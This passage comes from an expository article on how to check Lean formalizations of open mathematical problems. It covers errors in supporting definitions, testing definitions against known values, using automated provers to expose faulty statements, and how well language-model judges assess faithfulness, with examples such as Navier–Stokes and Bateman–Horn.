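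If someone other than the solver writes and reviews the definitions before a proof exists, nobody can adjust a definition to fit an argument or choose between readings afterwards. For example, AlphaProof Nexus disproved Problem 741 for natural density and proved it for upper density. A solver who could choose the definition afterwards could have announced whichever answer seemed more impressive.

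Early review is also easier to do well, because the reviewer has only a statement and its definitions to read, without a long proof or an announcement to respond to. Bloom reviewed the 18 machine-written statements in his and Adamczewski's benchmark when they assembled it in August 2026. Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark, reports that 17 of its problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Checking definitions for the first time at that pace would be difficult.

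A formal statement written before any proof exists can still be wrong, as LeanDojo's Navier–Stokes statement was. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures therefore recheck the statement whenever somebody reports a result on an open problem.

### The Jacobian and Hopf results

*Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs against the repository's existing statements confirmed two major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem. The two results require different amounts of reading.

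The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map from n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The repository contains the formal proof.

To check the definitions in a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a reader needs only standard algebra: polynomials, partial derivatives, determinants and inverses. The main risk is choosing the wrong number system. The conjecture is about systems such as the complex numbers, where repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, the map x − xᵖ has derivative 1 but sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it is an easy counterexample to any version of the conjecture that includes this arithmetic.

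Readers can also check this result without relying on Lean's definitions. The counterexample consists of three explicit polynomials, and computer algebra can confirm that their Jacobian determinant is constant. Over the complex numbers, any counterexample must also map two different points to the same point, which is easy to verify once the points are known.

The Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, requires more reading. A complex structure consists of patches that cover the sphere, each described by three complex coordinates, such that the change of coordinates between overlapping patches is complex-differentiable. Alpöge announced such a structure, and Boris Alexeev's separate Lean repository contains the formal proof.

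Here a reader has to check the definitions of the sphere, the patches and complex differentiability, and how the patches relate to the sphere. If the statement ignored which points of the sphere are close together, the problem would be trivial. The sphere has as many points as three-dimensional complex space, so one could match them up arbitrarily and copy the coordinates across. The definition must also require more than an "almost complex" structure, which only specifies how to multiply directions at each point by i. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that the six-dimensional sphere has an almost complex structure.

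### What to check beneath the Navier–Stokes statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under (A) and (B), smooth solutions always exist, and under (C) and (D), they can break down. (A) and (C) concern all of three-dimensional space, and (B) and (D) concern flows that repeat periodically. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of (C) and (D) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time.

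Skrivan drafted the Lean statement for Formal Conjectures eight months earlier, on 3 January, the day after he found the faults in LeanDojo's version. He kept the four alternatives separate. Joining (A) and (C) with "or" would have made the statement provable without any fluid dynamics, because if (A) fails for some initial flow with no force, rescaling that flow gives a breakdown at every viscosity, which proves (C).

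According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the repository's statement and changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. The new namespace changes the full names of definitions, so Comparator cannot match the adapted statement directly with the original, and a reader has to confirm that the changes are harmless. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean repository for the proof, includes instructions for running Comparator.

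Statements (C) and (D) say that for some initial velocity and some force, no solution exists. They become easier to prove if the file allows too many forces or initial velocities, or if it defines a solution too narrowly, which leaves fewer candidates to rule out. The table lists the main points to check, based on the May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*.

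| Definition | What it requires | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Force | It is smooth, and it and all its derivatives die away quickly | A force with a sudden jump rules out every smooth solution, so allowing one would make breakdown trivial |
| Initial velocity | It is smooth and has divergence 0. In (C) it also dies away quickly far from the origin | A constant wind through all of space has infinite energy, so no finite-energy solution can start from it |
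| Smoothness of a solution | Velocity and pressure are infinitely differentiable | A stricter requirement could exclude every solution |
| Energy, in (C) | The energy is finite at each time, with one bound for all times | Lean's ordinary integral gives 0 by default when the true value is infinite, so the file requires finite energy separately |
| Time derivative | At t = 0 it uses only times t ≥ 0 | An ordinary derivative would depend on the velocity at negative times, which has no meaning here |
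| Divergence | It is the sum of the partial derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ | It is 0 by default where the velocity is not differentiable, so the smoothness requirement is essential |
| Periodicity, in (D) | The force, velocity and pressure repeat with period 1 in each direction | The official text included the pressure only in a later correction |

The smoothness condition shows how small an error could be. In the file, it is `ContDiffOn ℝ (↑⊤)`, which means infinitely differentiable. Without the arrow, `⊤` would mean analytic in Mathlib. This is a stronger property, because an analytic function that is zero throughout some small region is zero everywhere. If velocity and pressure had to be analytic, the external force in the equation would have to be analytic too. A smooth force that acts only briefly and in a small region is not analytic, so no solution would exist for it, and (C) would follow in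 a few lines. LeanDojo had to correct the order of smoothness in its own version in September 2026.

For this proof, the conditions on the force and on what counts as a solution deserve the most attention. The conditions on the initial velocity matter less because OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and a velocity of 0 everywhere satisfies all of them. Google DeepMind's file requires the equation to hold at t = 0 and LeanDojo's requires it only afterwards, but this makes no difference because both sides of the equation are continuous up to t = 0.

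### The objection of Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a Lean proof may give no assurance about the written proof that accompanies it. They begin with the true inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead.

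They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches. One is in a lemma about reversing a derivative taken in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The other is in an estimate of the effect of pressure far from the origin. The paper bounds this effect using only the size of the difference between two velocity fields, while the Lean version also uses the size of that difference's gradient and a different method of proof.

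These are real differences between the two proofs. Both lemmas are steps in the argument, so the meaning of the final theorem does not depend on them. The extra derivative is not a problem, because the Lean lemma applies to infinitely differentiable functions. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

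A wrong definition would be a different and more serious problem. The written proof and the Lean proof could match line by line and contain no errors, but the formal theorem would still not be the intended one, and comparing the proofs would not reveal this. Bastounis and colleagues' concession therefore depends on the definitions in the table being right, which they did not set out to check.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Its repository describes the Lean code as formalizing the "results" in its papers, and the mismatches do not contradict that. But a reader could easily assume that Lean had also checked the written argument, and Bastounis and colleagues are right that it had not. They recommend ordinary peer review for the paper.

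They also prove a theorem about the difficulty of faithful translation. A textbook might take a polynomial p with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables and define n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. According to the theorem, if k is at least 9, no program can decide for every p whether n exists, even if the program could consult an infallible source on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

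The proof turns programs into polynomials, using a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 and that was later refined. For every program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. The number defined in the textbook therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Someone with the infallible source could test the inputs one by one and would eventually find such an input if there was one, but otherwise the search would never end. A more general version of the theorem makes the problem even harder by adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists".

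In the paper's example of a wrong definition, p = x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the textbook's number does not exist. A Lean translation that defines this number as an infimum still gives it the default value 0 and sets r to 1, and Lean then accepts the remark about (r + 1)².

The paper's summary, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", overstates the theorem's effect on individual conjectures. The theorem rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every text, but a particular definition can still be easy to check, as this example is. A translator can also admit to not knowing, or state the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes file has a separate smoothness requirement so that the derivatives in its equations exist.

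The paper also discusses a Meta project that gives better evidence about mistranslated statements. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined the formalized statements, could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted all this code, and Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that it was faithful to the books.

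Bastounis and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to catch as formal proofs grow, and mention Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof's length matters for checking or understanding the argument, but much less for deciding what has been proved. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so a reader needs to check only the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers.

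## Testing a definition against known facts

Comparator can confirm that a solver used the trusted definitions, but someone still has to check whether those definitions are right. One way is to prove in Lean facts that a correct definition must satisfy. If the definition is wrong, some of these statements will be false and therefore impossible to prove.

### Objects that should and should not qualify

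The simplest tests use one object that should satisfy the definition and one that should not. For the sum-distinct sets in Erdős Problem 1, they might look like this, with the proofs left out:

```lean
example : IsSumDistinctSet {1, 2, 4} 4       -- all eight subset sums differ
example : ¬ IsSumDistinctSet {1, 2, 3} 3     -- 1 + 2 = 3
```

In Lean, the keyword `example` states a theorem without naming it, and the *Formal Conjectures* README recommends it for tests. Lean can often prove small finite facts with the tactic `decide`, which computes the answer.

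A definition needs to be tested on an example that should satisfy it and on one that should not. If `IsSumDistinctSet` lost its condition on sums, {1, 2, 4} would still satisfy it, but so would {1, 2, 3}, so only the second test would fail. If a mistake left no set satisfying the definition, only the first test would fail.

A general lemma can test a definition on many objects at once. For example, every subset of a sum-distinct set should also be sum-distinct. The repository calls such lemmas API statements, after the programming term for the functions that other code calls to use a library. Its shared file on densities includes a proof that enlarging a set never lowers its density.

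### Known values and second definitions

If a definition produces numbers, they can be compared with published ones. *Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) describes a Lean library for the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). One of the library's entries is the list of prime powers, which the encyclopedia starts with an extra 1 (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, ...). Mathlib numbers the prime powers from 0 and the encyclopedia numbers its list from 1, so the Lean definition has to shift the index. If the shift were wrong by one, the second term would be 3 instead of 2.

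Another test is to define the same thing in two ways and prove that the definitions agree. The encyclopedia's first sequence, A000001, counts the groups with n elements, treating groups with the same structure as one. Moreira and Stubbs define it once through Mathlib's general theory of groups and once by counting the structurally different n-element subgroups of the group of permutations of n objects. Their proof that the two counts agree uses Cayley's theorem, which shows that every group with n elements has the same structure as one of these subgroups, because multiplying by a fixed element permutes the group's elements.

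Suppose the second definition had counted every subgroup with n elements, including those with the same structure. It would still have given the correct value, 1, for n = 1, 2 and 3, but at n = 4 it would have given 7 instead of 2. Checking only the first three terms would have missed the error, but any attempt to prove that the definitions agree for every n would have failed.

In Firsching's thread, Junyan Xu suggested a test of this kind for the Ramanujan tau function. Xu proposed keeping the infinite product in the repository, adding the finite one, and proving that both give the same τ(n). The proof would also have ruled out a default value for the infinite product.

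### Solved cases and implications

A solved special case tests the theorem line together with its definitions. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of Hadamard matrices, which are square arrays of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix of size 4k exists for every positive integer k. Mathematicians have found one for every k up to 166, so k = 167 is the first open case.

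If a formalizer left out the word "different", no matrix of these sizes would qualify, because a row agrees with itself everywhere. The formal conjecture would then be false even at k = 1, although a 4 × 4 matrix that meets the correct definition is easy to write down. Firsching gives this kind of check as a reason for including solved variants, and adds that they take little extra work once the definitions exist.

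One can also test two conjectures against each other. The Bateman–Horn conjecture should imply Schinzel's hypothesis, because if the number of n for which the polynomials are all prime grows without limit, there are infinitely many such n.

A Lean proof that Bateman–Horn implies Schinzel's hypothesis could not be completed if the formal version of Schinzel's hypothesis were too strong. For example, if it omitted the condition that no prime divides the product of the polynomials' values at every n, it would cover the polynomials n and n + 1, which are both prime only at n = 2. Bateman–Horn excludes this pair, so it could not be used to prove that both are prime for infinitely many n.

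The implication is much less useful for finding errors that make Bateman–Horn too strong. In the corrected file, Lean's default value for infinite products still made the conjecture false, and a false statement implies anything. The default even makes part of the proof easier. For n² + 1, Lean's product is 1, which is obviously positive, whereas proving that the intended product is positive requires a convergence argument.

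### Test-based design in Formal Conjectures

Contributors to the repository are supposed to supply tests along with any new definition. *Formal Conjectures* calls this test-based design and reports the following totals:

| Kind of statement | Total | Proved in the repository | No proof recorded anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test statements | 2,144 | 2,103 (98.1%) | 35 |
| API statements | 608 | 596 (98.0%) | 10 |
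| Solved research problems | 2,923 | 150 (5.1%) | 1,689 |

Tests and API statements make up 36.4% of the repository. The figure for solved research problems is low partly because the maintainers accept only proofs of up to about 25 to 50 lines and ask contributors to keep longer ones elsewhere.

An unproved test provides little assurance. When the tau file had only `sorry` as a proof of τ(2) = −24, Lean would also have accepted τ(2) = 24. The 98% figure means that contributors have proved most of the tests they wrote, but it does not measure how many definitions have tests or whether those tests would detect likely mistakes.

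Some other collections rely on expert review. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, 38 of which need new definitions, at an average of 2.4 each. Two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours checking this set and an easier one of the same size, which is at least 12 minutes per problem between them. Outside experts also helped. The description of this process mentions no tests of the new definitions. Review can catch errors that tests miss, but Lean can recheck a proved test whenever somebody changes the definition.

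### Integer sequences and their published terms

Nearly half of the repository's supporting statements concern integer sequences. Of its 1,800 statements from the OEIS, 1,455 are supporting, or about four for every open or solved research statement. The Erdős collection has about one supporting statement for every four research statements.

This is probably because a conjecture about a sequence usually needs a definition of that sequence, and the encyclopedia lists the sequence's first terms, each of which can be used as a test. Many Erdős problems need no definitions beyond Mathlib's, and those that need others rarely come with a table of correct values.

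Sequence A051293 counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose average is a whole number, and begins 1, 2, 5, 8. If a formalizer forgot "nonempty", the definition would also count the empty set, because Lean computes its average as 0/0 = 0. The sequence would then begin 2, 3, 6, 9, so checking the first term would reveal the mistake.

Benoit Cloitre's conjecture about this sequence would not have exposed the mistake. It gives a formula for the approximate size of the terms when n is large, and the allowed error grows without limit, so an extra 1 makes no difference. Adamczewski (2026) reports that an AI model has since proved the conjecture in *OEIS Open*, a test of language models on the 492 OEIS conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues had formalized with Gemini.

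Adamczewski considers the risk of misformalization relatively low for such conjectures, because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations and don't depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions. AlphaProof Nexus also had to prove each sequence's first terms. According to Adamczewski, human reviewers found no misformalizations among the 44 conjectures it resolved. This is encouraging, since wrong statements tend to be easier to settle and should be overrepresented among the solved ones. However, Tsoukalas and colleagues say only that 44 passed the review, so others may have failed it. Adamczewski reused all 492 statements without further checks and thinks at least some are probably wrong.

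Sequencelib compares terms on a larger scale. It started with 27,987 short programs from a machine-learning system by Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban, which searches for programs that reproduce OEIS sequences. Moreira and Stubbs translated the programs into Lean and ran them on every term in the main OEIS entry. If the OEIS had a longer list, they also tried a sample of 100 terms from it. They discarded 2,462 programs, about 9%, because a value disagreed with the OEIS, and skipped 68 for technical reasons. They tried to prove up to 100 values for each of the remaining 25,457 programs and produced more than 1.6 million theorems.

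These definitions all agree with the terms checked, but Gauthier and Urban's system chose the programs because they produced those terms. The programs do not come from the encyclopedia's English descriptions, so a program could follow a different rule that happens to give the same terms. Proving more of those terms would not reveal the difference.

Sequencelib can also automatically compute a value from a Lean definition and prove that the definition gives that value. If someone defined the powers of two as 3ⁿ by mistake, it would prove that the value at n = 1 is 3. Such a theorem tests the definition only if the value is checked against an outside source, as it was in the pipeline for the 25,457 sequences.

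### A test for each known error

Each faulty definition below would have failed a simple test. The last column gives a reasonable-looking test that the definition would have passed anyway.

| Definition | Test that exposes the fault | Test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| `HasOddCoeffs` | The constant polynomial 1 qualifies | 2x does not qualify |
| `HasPolynomialGrowth` | The integers qualify | The group with one element qualifies |
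| Covering in Problem 274 | ℤ/2 has a covering by two cosets | ℤ/2 is a covering of itself |
| Bateman–Horn polynomials | The constant polynomial 7 does not qualify | n² + 1 qualifies |
| Bateman–Horn constant | For n² + 1 it is between 0.68 and 0.69 | For the polynomial n it is 1 |
| τ as a finite product that starts at i = 0 | τ(1) = 1 | τ(mn) = τ(m)τ(n) if m and n have no common factor |
| LeanDojo's smooth solution | With no force, a fluid at rest is a solution for all time | A flow that violates the equations is not a solution for all time |
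| LeanDojo's NP | The halting problem is not in NP | Deciding whether a number is composite is in NP |

Most of the tests in the middle column are easy to think of, but the choice of example matters. The faulty definition of polynomial growth accepted every finite group, so a useful test needs an infinite group. The group with one element is the easiest to check, but it would not expose the error. Similarly, the polynomial n is the natural first check of the Bateman–Horn constant, but neither the missing degrees nor the default value affects the result.

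The same test on n² + 1 would have caught both errors, because Lean gives 1 in the original draft and 1/2 in the corrected file.

### Limits of testing

That test of the constant is hard to prove because it requires showing that the product converges when the primes are taken in increasing order. Testing the conjecture itself is harder still. For n up to a million, n² + 1 is prime 54,110 times, whereas a constant of 1/2 gives an estimate of about 39,300. A mathematician would take this as a strong sign of an error, but it cannot serve as a disproof in Lean because the conjecture concerns a limit, which no finite count can contradict. Solved cases would not help either, because n² + 1, the simplest example that would reveal either fault, is an open problem.

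Testing a definition against exact values can also be difficult. The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can write before it stops. Checking a new value requires determining which n-state machines stop, which can be a research problem.

Agreement on small cases can be misleading, even for elementary sequences. Sequence A263001 counts certain pairs of positive integers for each n. Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that there is exactly one pair only when n is 1, 4 or 6, but an AI model in Adamczewski's study proved that 51,156 also has exactly one. A definition that listed only 1, 4 and 6 would be wrong, but it would pass a test on every n up to 10. Another of Sun's conjectures has a counterexample at n = 550,172.

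A test can also repeat its author's misunderstanding. Someone who believed that `Partition` was the right concept for Problem 274 might test it on the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} of ℤ/6. Lean would confirm that they form a `Partition`, and this would reassure the author. Tests taken from a textbook or the OEIS, or written by someone else, are less likely to repeat the mistake.

Outside sources cannot help, however, if it is unclear which concept the problem refers to. The repository's density file has a proof that the even numbers have density 1/2, but this is true of natural, upper and lower density alike. The set of numbers with an odd number of digits distinguishes the three, so a test on it would show which density the Lean file uses, but not which one Burr and Erdős meant in Problem 741.

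## Finding errors by attempted proof, disproof and review

Tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Automated provers can catch others, because when a wrong definition makes a statement easy to prove or disprove, a prover tends to find the easy proof or disproof. Some wrong definitions don't make the statement any easier, and finding those takes a reader who knows the subject.

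### Attempting each statement and its negation

Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers across Formal Conjectures. For each statement, a prover searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. Most searches on open problems find neither. When a search succeeds, a person compares the Lean statement and its definitions with the source. If they match, the problem is solved and the maintainers relabel it. If they don't, the maintainers correct the statement, and later runs attempt the new version. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mainly uncover misformalizations.

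A wrong definition can make a statement too weak or too strong, so the search has to cover both proofs and disproofs. The fault in `HasPolynomialGrowth` gave Gromov's half of the theorem a trivial proof and Wolf's half a simple disproof, which a prover looking only for proofs would have missed.

Attempting a proof can expose a fault without anyone having to guess where it is. A trivial proof can result from a mistake in the theorem statement, in a definition several files away or in the English source. The easy answers to Problem 918, for instance, drew attention to a discrepancy between two papers from the 1960s.

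### How much a quick proof reveals

In a 2025 talk on the repository, Firsching gave the working rule that a statement is probably misformalized if it or its negation is trivially provable. The reasoning is that somebody would already have noticed an easy answer to a real open problem, so the Lean version probably states a different problem.

An example from the same talk shows that the rule has exceptions. Erdős Problem 730 concerns pairs of numbers n and m for which the binomial coefficients (2n choose n) and (2m choose m) have the same prime factors, such as 87 and 88. AlphaProof disproved a remark about this problem with the pair 10,003 and 10,005. This was a real counterexample and not a flaw in the Lean text. The second coefficient is the first multiplied by

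(3³ · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 107) / (5 · 23 · 29 · 41 · 61),

and all eleven of these primes divide both coefficients, so the multiplication neither adds a prime factor nor removes one.

How far to trust the rule depends on how often provers succeed on faithful statements. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of the statements in a collection are wrong, and that a prover quickly settles 30% of the wrong ones but only 1% of the faithful ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a quickly settled statement is wrong is

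(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.039 ≈ 77%.

If a better prover quickly settles 10% of the faithful statements, the 0.01 becomes 0.10 and the probability falls to 0.030 / 0.120 = 25%. The table gives the same calculation for a collection of 1,000 statements.

| | 1% of faithful statements settled | 10% of faithful statements settled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements settled quickly | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
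| Faithful statements settled quickly | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of quickly settled statements that are wrong | 30 of 39 (77%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Share of the other statements that are wrong | 70 of 961 (7.3%) | 70 of 880 (8.0%) |

A quick proof still raises the probability of an error from 10% to 25%, but three out of four such proofs now answer the intended question. A better prover would probably also settle more of the wrong statements. Even if it settled all of them, the probability of an error after a quick proof would be only 53%.

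Provers have very likely passed the 10% mark already for some collections. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9% of the 492 conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues took from the OEIS. Adamczewski then gave the same Lean statements to general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture and an average cost of $10 per success. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200.

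Errors in the statements may explain some of these successes. But for errors to explain even half of the 147, about 15% of the whole collection would have to be both wrong and easy, which seems unlikely given the clean review of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 results. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, which makes an easy proof less surprising.

Well-known problems are harder, so a quick proof of one remains more suspicious, though less so than it used to be. In spring 2026 AlphaProof Nexus settled only nine of 353 Erdős statements. The repository also has a fixed sample of 100 open statements from all its sources, and Google DeepMind's first modest runs solved none of them. The repository's maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof.

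As proofs become common, a reviewer learns more from how a proof works than from its existence. However strong the prover is, a proof suggests a fault in the formalization if it uses only the case n = 0, or if it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses without using the conclusion, as a proof about the old `HasOddCoeffs` would.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a check for problems with exactly one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. On 626 such problems, the check found errors in 1.8% of the Lean translations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of those by a group of freely downloadable translation models.

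This check can expose a fault only when a prover proves two answers, so better provers make it stronger. For the downloadable models' translations, the provers proved at least one answer for only 46% of the statements. The check is therefore of little use for most open problems, where provers cannot prove even one answer.

### Errors that leave a problem hard

A prover does not reveal a wrong definition that replaces one hard problem with another. The Bateman–Horn draft of June 2025 had two faults, only one of which a prover could have exposed: the default value of its infinite product makes a disproof possible. The draft also allowed constant polynomials, but this was harmless. Google DeepMind's documentation of the draft includes the condition that no prime may divide the product of the polynomials at every n, and a constant such as 7 fails this condition because it is always divisible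 by 7.

A prover has no such way to expose the missing product of degrees in `BatemanHornConstant`. If the infinite product were repaired, a disproof would have to show that there are fewer primes of the form n² + 1 than the faulty definition predicts, which is double the correct prediction, and nobody knows how to show that. The standard upper bound from sieve theory, the main tool for such estimates, is four times the correct prediction and twice the faulty one, so it rules out neither.

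A proof is no more likely, since the statement is false if the real conjecture is true. A prover would therefore fail to prove or disprove the statement, just as it would with a correct version.

A prover's failure to settle a statement quickly is weak evidence that the statement is right. In the illustration, a statement that the first prover could not settle quickly still has a 7.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the attempt. With the better prover, the chance is 8.0%, because it settles many more faithful statements but no additional wrong ones. Repeating the search may not help much, since most errors that survive one run leave the problem hard.

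No one noticed the missing degrees until Will Sawin, a reader who knew the formula, spotted them after the draft was already in the repository.

### Buzzard and Kontorovich on AI drafts

That draft had already prompted a disagreement about whether AI should write definitions. On 2 June 2025 Alex Kontorovich wrote in Firsching's thread that Claude Sonnet 4.0 had nearly produced the Lean statement of Bateman–Horn on its first attempt. The model had taken about 15 seconds.

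Kevin Buzzard replied, "I would never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures", because "there are no guardrails". The kernel rejects a bad proof written by an AI system, but nothing comparable stops a bad definition. Buzzard argued that people would have to check everything so carefully that it was unclear whether the AI saved any work.

Kontorovich agreed about the trust but not about the work, because "it's way easier to edit than to compose". Eric Wieser, one of the repository's main contributors, added that some mathematicians know which questions matter but do not know Lean. AI might let them contribute something, which could be better than nothing, but they could also ask experienced formalizers to take up a problem.

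Within three days of Kontorovich's first message, Sawin and Paul Lezeau had identified what the draft omitted. Kontorovich also briefly thought the draft had lost the condition that the polynomials be distinct, then realised that a finite set in Lean cannot contain the same element twice. Kontorovich took responsibility for the missing degrees, reasoning that checking an AI draft is entirely the human's job.

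Kontorovich is probably right that a draft saves time, especially for people who don't know Mathlib's names and notation. But someone editing a draft of the Bateman–Horn formula can easily overlook the missing degrees, because the formula looks plausible without them. Writing the formula out from a book requires copying the degrees. Buzzard's worry therefore seems well founded for definitions, at least when the editor doesn't compare the draft with a printed source line by line.

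### Review with AI tools

Practice has since moved towards Kontorovich's way of working but still includes the human check that Buzzard insisted on. Before the repository's release in May 2025, Buzzard and five other experts audited its general setup and first problems. People wrote the early contributions by hand. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most recent ones involve AI tools, including coding assistants and systems that translate whole problems into Lean. The repository now has a file of instructions for these tools.

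Every contribution still needs a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Reviewers increasingly use language models to compare the Lean text with its source, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove new statements before they enter the repository. AlphaProof can find a fault that no reader suspects, while a language model can detect a missing factor even when its omission makes the problem no easier, provided that the source includes that factor.

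Adam Marks, a newcomer to Lean, was an early user of this kind of review and described it in Firsching's thread in June 2025. Marks told Anthropic's Claude Code to act as a pedantic mathematician and find at least one critical flaw in a formal statement. It found real mistakes in statements Marks had written, but it tended to make flimsy complaints when there was nothing substantial to find.

### How well language models judge faithfulness

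Later studies have measured both kinds of mistake. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean compiled it and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three human reviewers then independently graded the 59 translations that Harmonic's system Aristotle returned for a random sample of 60 statements.

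The automatic verdict matched the majority of the reviewers in 54 of the 59 cases (91.5%). The reviewers judged 44 of the 46 translations that passed to be faithful. The rejections were less reliable. Six of the 13 rejected translations had not compiled, and the reviewers agreed with only four of the seven rejections made by the models. In a larger sample from another system, reviewers confirmed 54 of 67 such rejections (81%). Any two reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of the 59 cases, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as faithful.

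One of the translations shows that both people and models can miss an error caused by a default value. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0 by default, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis, and the Lean statement is false. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

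A model's rejection of a translation becomes weaker evidence of an error as translations improve, for the same reason that quick proofs become weaker evidence as provers improve. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the model's rejections are correct, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%.

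GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 of them. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections more closely and classified only four as translation errors. Opus was therefore partly checking its own work, and the same review procedure had missed about one error in six in an earlier trial.

These results provide little evidence about new supporting definitions. The study's own translation system, for example, was instructed not to invent any, so the judges mostly had to compare a theorem line with a textbook sentence.

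Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, come closer to the problem of definitions. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements, 296 of them unfaithful. Each pair includes the relevant source passages and the Lean declarations that the Lean statement uses. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking which phrase corresponds to which piece of Lean and whether the two agree, and the models had to do the same.

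| Measure for GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct overall verdict, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs | 93.1% |
| Unfaithful pairs in which it found every defect | 34.3% |
| Pairs with two or more defects in which it found every defect | 4.5% |
| Defects involving the surrounding context that it never linked to anything | 68.6% |

The model usually detected that something was wrong but rarely found every defect. Some links were missed because a model marked several separate correspondences as one. On average, the models tested missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

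After a reviewer corrects the first fault a model reports, the repository should have the file checked again, because it may contain others. The Bateman–Horn draft had at least two faults.

Defects that depend on context are also the most similar to a wrong supporting definition. In one FaithAlign example, a linear algebra textbook explains that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and much later states a theorem about a vector space over F. The Lean version covers only the complex numbers, but ProofNet, a well-known collection of formalized exercises, had published it as correct.

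Models did even worse when the researchers withheld the source passages. In 85 cases, the remaining material did not settle whether the Lean statement was faithful, and GPT-6 Astra recognised this only 28% of the time. In the other cases, it gave a definite verdict based on its own assumption. With the missing passages restored, it judged the same statements correctly in about 97% of cases. A reviewer using a model this way should therefore give it the source's definitions as well as the sentence to be checked.

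*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* tested two language-model judges on statements known to be wrong because Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers to each. Both judges rejected 83% of the statements, but both accepted 17 (7.6%). Both changed their verdict on all 17 when told about the two proofs and asked for an explanation.

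## How often errors are found and what a correction changes

*Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have corrected by type.

| Type | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% |
| Semantic | 103 | 35.4% |
| Implicit convention | 23 | 7.9% |
| Reporting | 15 | 5.2% |
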